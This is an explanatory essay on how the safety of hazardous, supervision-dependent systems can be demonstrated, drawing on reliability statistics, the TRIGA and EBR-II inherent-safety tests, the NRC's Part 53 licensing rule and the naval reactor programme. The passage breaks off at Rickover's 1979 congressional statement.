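# Can the safety of a hazardous technology be demonstrated when it depends on specialist supervision?

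## What it takes to show that a dangerous system is safe

A safety claim is a statement that a system will cause serious harm at no more than a certain rate under certain conditions. Operators of nuclear reactors, makers of aircraft and, more recently, developers of driverless cars and advanced artificial intelligence all make such claims, often without stating the rate or the conditions. A demonstration of safety is evidence that would lead a competent outsider to accept the claim without having to trust the person making it. Demonstrations are expensive, and for some of the most hazardous systems a full one would take too long to be practical.

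Many of these systems run under specialist supervision, which means that trained people continually monitor the system and intervene, and that it would be markedly more dangerous without them. A reactor has a control-room crew, and a prototype driverless car has a test driver ready to take the wheel. Such supervision often works very well, but because of it, nearly all the evidence about the system comes from times when specialists were present.

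### Two claims about one plant

A claim of specialised safe operation says that a plant is safe while a particular trained crew runs it under particular conditions. This is a legitimate claim, and an inspector can test it by watching the crew at work, putting them through simulated emergencies and counting incidents over the years. A claim of general safety is broader, because it has to hold for the ordinary range of operators, users and conditions, including lapses. It is a mistake to infer general safety from the crew's good record without evidence about what happens when the crew is tired, short-handed, replaced or gone.

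*Democracy and the Nuclear Stalemate*, a magazine essay in The New Atlantis on the politics of nuclear power, concludes that the real question about light-water reactors, the type in most nuclear plants, is whether the organisations behind them can be safe. Operators must keep coolant flowing even after they have shut the reactor down. Diablo Canyon, a California plant with a reputation for vigilance, needs more than seven times as many workers, including outside consultants, as a fossil-fuel station of similar output. The essay's conclusion goes a little too far, since how bad things get when the organisation fails still depends on the reactor itself. But it explains why a good record at one plant may be little evidence that the same reactor would be safe under a different operator.

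The problem takes another form in software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that people speak loosely of a program's reliability when they mean its reliability in a particular environment. The same operating system crashes far more often at one site than at another. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to predict reliability in one environment from measurements in another, because nobody knew how to compare the stress that two environments put on a program.

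### What lapses do to the total

Suppose that the chance of serious harm at some plant is 1 in a million per year under proper supervision and 1 in 100 per year without it, and that supervision lapses 1% of the time, or about three and a half days a year. (The figures are invented.) The yearly chance of harm is then

(0.99 × 0.000001) + (0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0001

or about 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times the specialist figure, and 99% of it comes from the lapses. If the crew became ten times better at its job while on duty, the total would fall by less than 1%. If the lapses became ten times rarer, it would fall by a factor of about nine.

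| Share of time without supervision | Time per year | Yearly chance of harm | Part due to lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36.5 days | 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 3.65 days | 1 in 9,900 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 8.8 hours | 1 in 91,000 | 91% |
| 0.01% | 53 minutes | 1 in 500,000 | 50% |

So an operator must keep lapses to less than an hour a year in total to come within a factor of two of the specialist figure.

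The sum applies the law of total probability, and reliability theorists use the same form for other purposes. Littlewood and Strigini recommend giving each assumption behind a safety argument a probability of holding. Where nobody knows how the system behaves when the assumption fails, they suggest supposing, conservatively, that the system fails too. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, does this for software that may contain faults. If the assumption is that the plant's supervisors are doing their job, the conservative rule raises the yearly figure to about 1 in 100. An operator who has only ever run the plant under supervision has no evidence to justify lowering it.

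The calculation also assumes that lapses occur at random, which may not be true. A flood can cut the power and keep the relief crew at home on the same night. Littlewood and Strigini similarly observe that backup components tend to fail together because they share an environment. The true risk is higher than calculated if lapses cluster when the plant most needs supervision, and lower if the crew relaxes only when the plant is cold and quiet. Showing that the plant is safe therefore requires evidence about when lapses happen.

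### Counting failures that have not happened

A failure rate is harder to measure than most engineering quantities because testers estimate it by counting failures, and a safe system rarely fails. Their only evidence is the length of time it has run without failing.

When a series of trials has produced no failures, statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high the failure rate could still be. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit on p is the value at which that chance is only 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Three hundred trials without a failure therefore support a claim of no more than 1 failure in 100, and three thousand support 1 in 1,000. Supporting the specialist figure in the invented example, 1 in a million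 per year, would take three million plant-years without a failure, all properly supervised.

Even a worldwide industry is slow to accumulate evidence of safety from its operating record. The nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg gave a real example in a later essay, *Science and Its Limits*. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the world's light-water reactors ran for about 1,500 reactor-years without another melted core. If the chance of a melt had been 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, there would have been a 22% chance of no melts in that period, so Weinberg could say with 78% confidence that the chance was lower. He calculated that if 500 reactors then ran until the year 2000 without a melt, he could say with 95% confidence that the chance was no more than 1 in 3,000.

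Aviation's best-known requirement is much stricter. In the usual reconstruction, given by Rushby, a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, logs about ten million hours. If each aircraft has a hundred potentially catastrophic faults and the fleet should see none of them in its lifetime, each fault may occur no more than about once in a billion hours. In 1993 two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, examined what it would take to confirm figures of this order by testing, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and found the answer absurd. A billion hours is about 114,000 years. Running a single unit that long without failure would give only 63% confidence that it fails no more than once per billion hours. Reaching 95% confidence would take about 342,000 years, by the rule of three.

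Testing many copies at once helps only a little. Butler and Finelli give the example of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. With ten copies on test, about as many as the cost usually allows, the expected wait for the first failure is 114,155 years, and with ten thousand copies it is still 114 years. Running the tests faster than real time is more promising. They calculate that a program which receives one input a day in service, but can be tested ten times a second, would need only about sixteen months of testing. However, a flight-control computer already takes in at least ten inputs a second, so testing it at that rate would save no time. Computers have since become much faster, and Littlewood and Strigini, looking back at their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), accept that testers can now simulate very long runs. The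 remaining doubt is whether testers can trust the simulator and whatever decides that an output was correct.

Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 result puts the difficulty in a form that is easier to feel. Start from near ignorance, treating every possible failure rate as equally likely, and let the system run for a time t₀ without failing. The chance that it survives a further time t is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

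which is exactly one half when t equals t₀. A thousand clean hours give even odds of another thousand and a 1 in 11 chance of another ten thousand. This agrees with the rule of three, since under the same starting assumption the chance that the true rate exceeds 3/t₀ works out at 5%. The rule gives a ceiling on the rate, while the even odds come from averaging over all the rates that remain possible.

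Littlewood and Strigini themselves call their flat starting assumption, which treats the assessor as knowing almost nothing about the system, rather unrealistic. So they also worked backwards, asking what an assessor must have believed beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that the system has an even chance of lasting a million. In their example, the assessor must already have given it a 46% chance of lasting that long. The test added only four percentage points, and the rest of the confidence came from the prior belief. A strong prior belief may be justified, but then an outsider needs to see the justification.

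Repairs make safety harder to demonstrate. When engineers fix a fault found in testing, they change the system, so its earlier test record no longer fully applies. The fix may have introduced a new fault, and the only sure way to find out is to run the system for a long time again. Later repairs also improve reliability less, because the faults that cause the most frequent failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control program. At its 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the average failure-free run the program had reached by then. By the 130th failure, the ratio had risen to 70.

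All of this assumes that test conditions resemble real ones. Downer (2019), a sociologist of technology, argues in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* that nobody can ever be certain of that, because the list of factors that might matter is potentially endless and testers can control only the ones they have thought of. Downer's example is the Fukushima reactors, whose flood defences worked as designed in 2011. The designers had chosen the height of the defences based on a mistaken belief about the largest possible tsunami, and the regulators' models relied on the same belief, so no check would have exposed it. Downer concedes that seismology had advanced by the time of the accident and that one could blame the operators for not keeping up. The argument holds even if they were at fault, because every safety claim depends on some conditions that nobody has noticed.

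### Hand-waving

Because complete proof is often unattainable, a lower standard that anyone can apply is useful. A safety claim is hand-waving if the person making it names no failure modes, gives no mechanism, states no conditions under which the safety would lapse, and does not say what would refute it. A failure mode is a specific way the system can go wrong, including the steps that lead from cause to harm.

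An outsider can check a safety claim that states what the operators must do, how quickly they must do it, and how often they have succeeded. For example, a plant manager might say, "If both feedwater pumps stop, the boilers run dry in thirty minutes unless someone opens the emergency valve. In sixty unannounced drills, the crew has opened it in time every time. We do not make this claim for shifts with fewer than two qualified operators." The outsider can ask why the limit is thirty minutes, check the rosters and run a drill. A single drill in which nobody reached the valve in time would count against the claim. By the rule of three, sixty successes in sixty drills show, at 95% confidence, that the crew misses no more than about one emergency in twenty, which is a modest result. If the manager had said only, "We have the best operators in the industry and we take safety extremely seriously,"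 the outsider would have had nothing to check and no way to estimate how often the crew fails.

The most common substitute for such detail is an account of effort. According to 1994 slides from SRI, the Californian research institute where Rushby worked, engineers cannot show "how well you've done" for the most demanding systems, so they offer evidence of "how hard you tried" instead. Effort does count as evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini worked out how much it counts for a development method that has succeeded every time so far. If nothing is known about the method beforehand, the chance that the next project succeeds after n successes in n projects is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten successes out of ten leave a 1 in 12 chance of failure. This assumes that someone has checked that the ten earlier products were as reliable as their makers hoped. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that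 engineers who work to IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, still could not agree on what they were entitled to claim after following its recommended practices.

A manager who makes the vague claim that a plant is safe because its operators are the best in the industry may be right, but a listener can't tell this manager from one who would say the same at a plant about to fail. A specific claim can also be wrong. The Fukushima designers could have named the flood, the wall and the height at which the wall would fail, and still have misjudged the tsunami. But an outside seismologist could have disputed the height with them.

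### Trans-science and the engineer's reply

Weinberg thought that this kind of argument could not settle some questions about rare accidents. In 1972 he coined the word "trans-science" for questions that people ask of science but that science cannot answer. In a later essay, he assigned to science the events that follow fixed laws or whose probability researchers can state precisely, and to trans-science those whose probability is itself highly uncertain. One of his examples is the genetic harm from very small doses of radiation. To detect an effect at 100 millirems with 95% confidence, experimenters would have to examine many millions of mice, and they would still have to guess how the results apply to people. The frequency of severe reactor accidents is also a trans-scientific question. As The New Atlantis recounts, Weinberg held that scientists have no monopoly on wisdom in such matters,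 and that they help most by marking where the science stops.

*Science and Trans-Science*, a letter to the journal *Minerva*, objected that Weinberg had conflated questions science can never answer with those it cannot answer yet. A failure rate is the second kind of question, since Weinberg himself wrote that time "annihilates uncertainty in estimates of accident probability". But the answer can come only from running the system, and the people who live near it bear the risk in the meantime.

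An engineer might object that this argument would also count against bridges and lifts, which are reliable even though nobody waited 114,000 years before using them. Littlewood and Strigini agree that very reliable products exist, including some with complex software. They cite the American telephone exchanges that reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Engineers achieve such reliability by building in more strength than the job requires, keeping designs simple, debugging prototypes at length and changing only a little from one generation to the next.

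Extra strength is reassuring in a physical structure because loads are continuous, so a beam that holds ten tonnes will hold five. Software fails on particular, unobvious combinations of inputs, so passing a hard test doesn't guarantee that it will pass an easy one. Human attention may well be more like software than like the beam. A crew that has handled an emergency can still miss a small leak on a dull night, and nobody knows how to build a crew with a safety margin of two, as engineers can with a floor.

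Engineers can also use uncertain numbers for more modest purposes. Weinberg's essay defends probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often accidents will happen by combining the failure rates of parts and people along listed sequences of events. Its absolute estimates may be wrong by a factor of ten, but it is much better at comparing two reactors that differ only in having one or two backup feedwater systems. It also reveals weak points that the owner can then fix. Engineers can also rely less on any single part. Under British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s, assessors could never credit safety-critical software with better than one failure in 10,000 demands, which pushed designers towards separate, redundant protection.

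Practitioners disagree about whether to use probabilities here at all. Littlewood and Strigini report that some practitioners they respect consider numerical targets for design faults a waste of effort and an invitation to self-deception. Others had used the 1993 argument as an excuse, reasoning that since nobody can demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours, certifying aircraft software without such a demonstration must be acceptable. Littlewood and Strigini reject both views. They say they never proposed a fixed limit on what testing can establish, and that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. If using numbers exposes weak grounds for confidence before a system enters service, they consider that a benefit. This seems right, especially for supervised systems, where the weakest evidence usually concerns the chance of harm when nobody competent is watching.

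A designer can reduce the danger directly by building a machine that does little damage when left alone. Weinberg doubted that a totally safe reactor was usually possible, at least at an affordable cost, but reactor engineers have tested the idea physically. Other kinds of evidence include the operating record of the US Navy's reactors, the calculated reliability of airliners and the years of service that checked it, and the miles that driverless cars have covered with no supervisor on board. Developers of advanced AI point to monitored use inside their own companies. In several industries, the evidence is now presented as a safety case, a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting.

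## Reactors designed to be safe without a skilled operator

A reactor has engineered safety if it depends on added devices, such as pumps, valves and alarms, that have to work when an accident starts. It has inherent safety if the physics or structure of the design limits the harm, so that no device or person has to act. Most of today's power plants rely heavily on engineered safety. According to The Scientist's *Scientists and Education*, Alvin Weinberg complained while still director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory that American reactors had become "loaded down with safety system after safety system". Reactors with inherent safety are simpler to run, and their safety is easier to demonstrate because engineers can sometimes start the accident on purpose and let outsiders watch.

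### The TRIGA research reactor

General Atomic, a company in San Diego, began with a three-month workshop on peaceful reactors in the summer of 1956. Freeman Dyson worked there in a group led by the physicist Edward Teller. In *Building a safe reactor at General Atomics*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in 1998, Dyson recalled that Teller defined a safe reactor as one that could not blow up even if a crowd of school children were let into the control room and did whatever they liked. Such a reactor would be safe with about the least qualified operators imaginable, and an explosion caused by anything they did would refute the claim that it was safe.

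The group's main worry was a runaway chain reaction. Fission releases fast neutrons, which split uranium much more readily once they have been slowed by collisions with a light element, usually hydrogen. In an ordinary water-cooled reactor, the hydrogen is in the water. If someone suddenly pulls out the control rods, which absorb neutrons, the power can shoot up in a fraction of a second. The fuel gets very hot, but the water has no time to warm up and keeps slowing neutrons, so the runaway can continue until it destroys the reactor.

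Dyson's answer was to put much of the hydrogen inside the fuel. TRIGA fuel is a solid mixture of uranium and zirconium hydride, and Dyson describes what happens when it overheats in Web of Stories' *How the warm neutron principle works*:

1. The power rises and the fuel heats up. The hydrogen in the fuel heats up with it, within about a microsecond.
2. Neutrons that collide with hot hydrogen end up faster than neutrons that collide with cold hydrogen.
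3. Faster neutrons are less likely to split uranium, so more of them escape from the fuel.
4. The water outside is still cold and absorbs neutrons as well as it did before. Neutrons that would have caused fissions are lost there, and the surge dies out.

Engineers call this property of the fuel a large, prompt, negative temperature coefficient of reactivity. Reactivity measures how far a chain reaction is from just sustaining itself. Power is steady at zero reactivity and falls when reactivity is negative. According to a safety page from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the TRIGA coefficient works independently of any external controls.

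Within about two years the company had a working reactor, which it demonstrated to a large public audience. Niels Bohr pressed a button, and compressed air threw the controls out of the core. By Dyson's account the power reached 1,000 megawatts within a millisecond, as much as a large power station produces. The reactor shut the surge down within two milliseconds, with no moving parts, and settled at its design power of about one megawatt. (Dyson says the surge reached a million times the design power, but the factor is a thousand.) The pulse was too short to do any damage. A thousand megawatts for a millisecond is one megajoule, about enough to bring three litres of water to the boil.

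The pulse test is good evidence. The experimenters did roughly the worst thing a child at the controls could do, in front of witnesses who could see the result without having to trust them. Anyone with a TRIGA built for pulsing can repeat the test. But it demonstrates safety only against a sudden withdrawal of the control rods in a core loaded as designed, not against someone loading the wrong fuel or draining the cooling water.

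A TRIGA is also small. Radioactive material in a reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, at first about 6% of the previous power. For a one-megawatt reactor that is 60 kilowatts, which a pool of water absorbs easily. For a large power station with a thermal output of 3,000 megawatts, it is 180 megawatts, so making the reactor safe also requires a way to remove that heat.

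General Atomics' *TRIGA® History* lists 66 facilities in 24 countries, with steady powers from 20 kilowatts to 16 megawatts, and claims an "unblemished safety record". The company sells the reactor, and it neither gives the total years of operation nor defines "unblemished". If the 66 reactors had averaged thirty years each without a serious accident, those 1,980 reactor-years would show only, by the rule of three, that the serious accident rate is below about 1 in 660 per reactor-year, with 95% confidence. The case for the TRIGA's safety therefore depends much more on the pulse and the physics behind it than on the record.

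### Two tests in Idaho

Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) was closer to a real power station. Argonne National Laboratory ran it in Idaho from 1964 to 1994. It produced 62.5 megawatts of heat and about 20 megawatts of electricity, and its coolant was liquid sodium. The core, main pumps and heat exchanger sat in a tank holding about 340 cubic metres of sodium. In normal running, sodium entered the core at 371°C and left at 473°C, according to *Plant Inherent Control Testing in EBR-II* by Chang, Mohr and colleagues. Because sodium boils at about 900°C, the tank didn't need high pressure to keep the coolant liquid, and the pool could absorb a lot of heat in an emergency.

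On 3 April 1986 the operators ran two accident tests on the reactor, both starting from full power. *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987) gives the fullest account. In the first test, the operators cut power to the pumps that pushed sodium through the core. In the second, they stopped the secondary loop, which carried heat from the tank to the steam plant. Normally either event would lead to a scram, the rapid insertion of control rods that stops the chain reaction.

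In the loss-of-flow test, the main pumps took about 95 seconds to coast to a stop. The core warmed quickly because less sodium was carrying away its heat. By Chang and colleagues' account, temperatures peaked after about 90 seconds, then fell well below the peak as the fission power dropped towards zero. Pete Planchon, who led the tests, says in Argonne National Laboratory's *Passively safe reactors rely on nature to keep them cool* (2002) that the temperature settled near its normal operating level within ten minutes.

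The core shut itself down by expanding. As the fuel heats up, it expands, so its uranium nuclei move slightly apart and neutrons hit fewer of them. The surrounding sodium and steel also expand and reflect fewer neutrons back into the core. Both effects reduce reactivity, so the power falls until it roughly matches the remaining coolant flow.

The type of fuel strongly affects how hot the coolant must get to hold the reaction down. Most power reactors use uranium oxide, which conducts heat badly, so at full power the fuel is much hotter than the coolant. When the power drops, the oxide cools a long way, which adds reactivity, and the coolant has to become hotter still to offset it. EBR-II's metal fuel conducted heat well and ran closer to the temperature of the sodium coolant, so it added less reactivity as it cooled. Planchon and colleagues estimate that at least 85% of the feedback depended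 on the ratio of power to flow, which is why a modest rise in temperature was enough.

The loss-of-heat-sink test was gentler, and readers can check its result with one division. Physicists measure reactivity in dollars. One dollar is the amount at which a chain reaction can grow without the small share of neutrons that fission products release late. Going from zero to full power heated EBR-II's core, which used up about 30 cents of reactivity, and those 30 cents came back when the power fell. But the tank could not shed its heat, so it warmed up, and each extra degree in the sodium entering the core removed about 0.72 cents. A rise of about 42°C (30 divided by 0.72) should therefore cancel the 30 cents. Chang and colleagues report that the reactor settled 45°C above its starting inlet temperature, at about 416°C, which is cooler than the sodium leaving the core in normal operation.

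Argonne had calculated these results in advance. The team had worked up to the full-power tests over two years, comparing measurements with predictions at each step. They ran nineteen loss-of-flow tests, starting at 16.7% power in May 1985. An outsider therefore had more evidence than a single day's success, which could have been luck. *Demonstration of passive safety features in EBR-II*, a conference paper, reports that about sixty visitors watched the final tests, thirteen of them foreign specialists in this type of reactor.

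Much later, the International Atomic Energy Agency organised an independent check in which twenty-one organisations from eleven countries modelled the loss-of-flow test and a companion test with a normal scram. They worked from the specifications in Sumner and Wei (2012), *Benchmark Specifications and Data Requirements for EBR-II Shutdown Heat Removal Tests*. Participants outside Argonne saw the measurements only after submitting their first results. Sumner and Moisseytsev, in *Simulations of the EBR-II Tests SHRT-17 and SHRT-45R*, describe Argonne's own new model, which predicted the power reasonably well but was wrong by about 40% on the small flow through the outer part of the core. They suspect that either the measurements were inaccurate at very low flow or the model leaves out some relevant effects. The error matters little for the shutdown, since the inner core dominates the feedback,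 but the models were not yet good enough to replace the experiment.

### What stayed switched on

In the loss-of-flow test, the operators bypassed the automatic shutdowns (scrams) that would normally respond to low flow, but they installed a special one that would have dropped the control rods if sodium in an instrumented fuel assembly became too hot. In the loss-of-heat-sink test, the normal scrams stayed active, and the core cooled too quickly to trigger them. The physical result stands because no scram acted in either test. People often describe both tests as having been run with the automatic shutdown systems off, but this is roughly right only for the loss-of-flow test, and the people in the building were at less risk than it suggests.

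Planchon and colleagues are unusually clear about what could have gone wrong:

- **The pumps might have stopped too quickly.** The 95-second rundown depended on new controls that kept each pump connected to its motor-generator set, whose stored energy kept the pump turning. At high power, an abrupt stop would have needed a scram to keep temperatures within limits.
- **A control rod might have run out of the core.** A withdrawn rod could easily have overpowered the feedback and overheated the fuel. The team switched off the rod motors to rule this out, while leaving the rods free to drop.
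- **The fuel might have failed.** The calculated upper limit for the cladding, the steel tube around the fuel, was 802°C with a 95-second rundown from full power. The usual limit for an expected mishap was 715°C. The team heated fuel in furnaces, and then ran one assembly hot in the reactor until it broke, to show that the cladding could survive the higher temperature for long enough. With a rundown of 300 seconds, the calculated limit was only 672°C.

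Inherent safety in EBR-II therefore depended partly on engineering. No one had to switch on the spinning mass, but someone had to build it heavy enough and keep it connected to the pump. The demonstration also relied on trained specialists, who followed written procedures they had rehearsed by walking through the plant and re-measured the core's feedback just before the tests. Their involvement doesn't undermine the finding that the reactor could remain safe without specialists, because none of them had to do anything once the pumps stopped.

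### What the tests left open

Both tests concerned accidents in which the reactor loses cooling. Both Argonne papers say that accidents in which the power surges, for example because a control rod moves out, still had to be demonstrated. Later official accounts are less precise. Kotek (2016), in *30th Anniversary of the Experimental Breeder Reactor-II Heat Removal Tests*, wrote for the US Department of Energy that the EBR-II team had proved that reactors can be made "virtually immune" to the type of accident that happened at Chernobyl three weeks after the tests. But a power surge destroyed the Chernobyl reactor, and the tests did not include surges. Sackett (1997), in *Operating and Test Experience with EBR-II, the IFR Prototype*, reports some separate evidence on surges. In another Argonne test reactor, metal fuel had a wide margin before it failed and moved in a way that helped to stop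 the reaction, but those tests used samples of fuel rather than a whole plant.

Sodium reacts violently with air and water, and in the steam plant a metal wall separates sodium from water. EBR-II used double tubes there, so that if one cracked the other would stop the leak. Sackett says that it was one of very few sodium-cooled plants never to have had a leak in its steam generators. This is a good record for engineered safety, but it also suggests that leaks were common elsewhere. The shutdown tests don't show whether a plant is safe against such leaks, or against a blockage that starves a single fuel assembly of sodium while the rest of the core behaves normally.

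They don't cover sabotage either. The feedback protects against equipment that stops working and people who do nothing, but a saboteur could withdraw the rods or let air into the sodium.

Whether these results hold for larger reactors is less certain. Planchon and colleagues calculated that large reactors with metal fuel would have similar feedback, but expected much less favourable results with oxide fuel. Removing the remaining heat also gets harder as a reactor grows. According to Sackett, studies had shown that cooling the outside of the vessel with air was practical up to about 300 megawatts of electrical output. Coolers that dip into the sodium could in principle serve a reactor of any size. These were calculations for untested plants much larger than EBR-II, which produced 20 megawatts.

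The reactor had been running at power for almost 22 years when the tests took place, so the results are reassuring about a plant of that age. Sackett thought that, apart from parts that are easy to replace, the only real limit on the reactor's life was radiation damage to structures in the core. The shutdown depends on how those structures expand, so a prudent owner would repeat the measurements as the structures age, and would also need to repeat them whenever the core changes.

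### One mistake or a thousand

Making a machine safe has an advantage over relying on its users, who may not know which dangers to ask about. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines someone asking a powerful language model for a cheap fusion generator that they can build in a garage. The design works and the plans spread, but the generator can easily be turned into a bomb, which the user never thought to ask about. Wentworth concludes that a system is not safe if its safety relies on a human asking the right questions. A table saw is less of a problem because its dangers are obvious, but a designer can still add a brake that stops the blade when it touches skin.

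In the comments, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, found this too obvious to be worth saying. Shah wrote that nothing is inherently safe, since people may always have overlooked a danger, and that what matters is how likely and how bad it is. Wentworth replied with a story about a bomber that had identical levers for the flaps and the landing gear, side by side. Pilots kept retracting the wheels as they came in to land, until someone fixed a small rubber wheel to one of the levers. Wentworth also compared safety to rolling dice. A designer who deals with a hazard rolls once, at the start, while users who have to deal with it roll every time they use the system, and some of those rolls will go badly.

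Suppose a user has a 0.1% chance of a serious lapse at each use, and a designer has a 10% chance of getting the same thing wrong in the design. The user's chance of at least one lapse in n uses is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which first exceeds 10% at the 106th use and is about 63% for 1,000 uses. From the 106th use onwards, the designer is therefore less likely to have made the mistake than the user, even though the designer's risk is 100 times the user's risk at each use.

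Shah accepted the dice analogy but thought the conclusion too strong. Accident rates seem to have fallen over the last few centuries as people have learned how accidents happen, and they may keep falling towards zero. If the chance of a lapse shrinks fast enough, the total chance of a lapse stays limited however long people use the system. The table shows what happens when the chance starts at 0.1% per use and shrinks at different speeds.

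| Change in the chance of a lapse at each use | After 100 uses | After 1,000 uses | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| Shrinks by 0.1% | 9% | 47% | 63% |
| Shrinks by 1% | 6% | 10% | 10% |

Shah is right that repeated use doesn't make disaster certain. The remaining disagreement is about how fast people learn, which depends partly on the type of harm. People learned to fly safely partly by studying crashes. If the first serious lapse is a catastrophe, they have to learn from near misses and drills, and do most of that learning early. New users also start from the beginning. The average risk may fall steadily in an experienced company but stay the same among people who have just bought the machine, or who have downloaded an open-weight AI model, which anyone can run without the developer's supervision.

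Wentworth's picture of design as a single roll of a die understates the risk in one respect, because a design mistake is present in every copy and can hurt all the users at once. The picture also fits inherent safety much better than engineered safety, since thermal expansion doesn't stick or wear out. A relief valve that sticks once in every 1,000 demands has a 63% chance of failing at least once over 1,000 demands, the same as the careless user. Engineers can, however, test a design before anyone depends on it, as they did with the pulse at San Diego and the tests in Idaho.

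### Weinberg's Faustian bargain

Weinberg's best-known statement about nuclear power is that it is a Faustian bargain. He made it in a 1971 lecture, which *Science* published the following year. Nuclear engineers, he said, offer society an energy source that is practically inexhaustible, because breeder reactors make their own fuel, and nearly free of pollution if people handle it properly. In exchange, they ask for constant vigilance and for institutions that last far longer than any society is used to. Weinberg (1996), *社会制度と原子力(その2)*, the Japanese translation of a sequel to the essay, quotes the passage again. In this report's terms, he was saying that nuclear power has specialised safe operation, and that society has to maintain a body of specialists indefinitely.

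By the mid-1980s, after the accident at Three Mile Island, Weinberg was also arguing for inherently safe reactors, whose safety would depend on physics and chemistry rather than on operators or electromechanical devices. This is more consistent than it seems with his view that nuclear technology requires permanent vigilance, because that requirement is a good reason to look for reactors that need less of it.

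The invented plant from the previous section shows how much there is to gain. Its yearly chance of serious harm was 1 in a million under supervision and 1 in 100 without it, and supervision lapsed 1% of the time, for a total of about 1 in 10,000. Suppose that a better design cuts the unsupervised figure to 1 in 10,000 and changes nothing else. The total becomes

(0.99 × 0.000001) + (0.01 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.000002

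or about 1 in 500,000. To get the same result by better supervision alone, the operator would have to reduce the lapses from three and a half days a year to 53 minutes.

Even these reactors need some supervision. Someone still has to guard the fuel, look after the waste and check that the plant hasn't changed since it passed its test. Unlike monitoring a control room, this work can be done on a schedule by an inspector, and a missed week rarely leads directly to an accident. But nobody notices immediately if the work stops, so an institution could neglect it for years.

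### Licensing a plant that does not rely on its operators

In March 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) completed Part 53, a licensing framework for advanced reactors that turns this distinction into law. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) describes it as the first new framework since 1989. It is optional (Beveridge & Diamond, *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*), so developers can still apply under the older rules, which regulators developed for water-cooled reactors. The rule took effect on 29 April (NRC, 2026).

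Under the older rules, the NRC licenses each reactor operator individually. Part 53 creates a class of "self-reliant-mitigation facilities", which the law firm Perkins Coie describes as plants that can meet the safety criteria without human action to deal with the accidents in their licensing analysis. These plants may use "generally licensed reactor operators", who don't need individual licences from the NRC because the safety case doesn't depend on what they do in an emergency. The rule still sets requirements for staffing and training.

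This seems a sensible way to write the rule, because it ties lighter requirements for operators to a specific claim about the machine that an outsider can dispute. Its weakness is that a design may need no human help with any accident its developers analysed and still need it in one they missed. EBR-II would have looked self-reliant to anyone who considered only loss of cooling, but much less so to someone who thought of a control rod running out during the test. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) notes that applicants must consider risk explicitly, through probabilistic risk assessment, other systematic methods or both. These methods are good for finding accident sequences, but they can't guarantee a complete list.

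The NRC also wants to approve reactors faster. Jeremy Bowen, an NRC official, told reporters he expects the agency to approve designs in 18 months or less, and that applications might cost half as much as before, or less. In April 2026 the agency issued a separate rule, *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process*. Supporters think a change was overdue. American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* points out that only two reactors became operational in nearly forty years under the previous process. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, argues that the old rules date from a time when engineers knew less and had poorer tools for analysing safety, and that the new licensing rule removes friction that no longer serves a purpose.

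Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute before Part 53 was final, object to the wider push for speed, which they attribute partly to AI companies' demand for electricity. They argue that political pressure is making regulators less independent and weakening long-standing principles on radiation exposure without well-researched replacements. They also oppose using language models to draft licensing documents, because the work is meant to help people understand why the plant is safe. Small modular reactors, which many developers hope to license, have little operating history, and Guerra and Khlaaf count only five in operation. They also point out that the first large probabilistic risk assessment of American reactors, in 1975, overlooked causes of accidents such as earthquakes and ageing equipment.

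They object to fast-tracking in general, not to the new class of operators, but the two are connected. If a plant relies on its design rather than on a good crew who may catch a reviewer's mistake, the review is the main chance to find out that the design is wrong, so it is a poor place to save time. Delay has drawbacks too, and some of the old process probably did little for safety. Testing the plant would help more than a longer review of the paperwork. Planchon and colleagues found that small, harmless experiments, in which they varied the flow by up to 30% and watched the power respond, were a highly reliable guide to how EBR-II would behave in the full accidents. They thought the owners of new plants could easily do the same. A regulator could require such tests before accepting that a plant is self-reliant, and again whenever the owner changes the fuel.

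## Naval reactors and Three Mile Island: a record that did not transfer

The US Navy has run reactors since 1953 and reports that it has never had a reactor accident. Unlike the TRIGA, its reactors depend on skilled crews, who train for a year before joining a ship and practise emergencies throughout their service. The naval programme is probably the best evidence that specialist supervision can keep a hazardous machine safe for decades. However, that safety may not carry over when people from the programme run a different reactor. The four men who first responded to the accident at Three Mile Island, a civilian plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979 had all served in the nuclear Navy. They cut back the emergency cooling while the reactor was losing water.

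### Rickover's system

Eight weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, a congressional subcommittee asked Admiral Hyman Rickover to explain the naval reactor programme, which he had founded and led for about thirty years. Rickover (1979) said in *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN* that he was responsible for 153 reactors, most of them in submarines.

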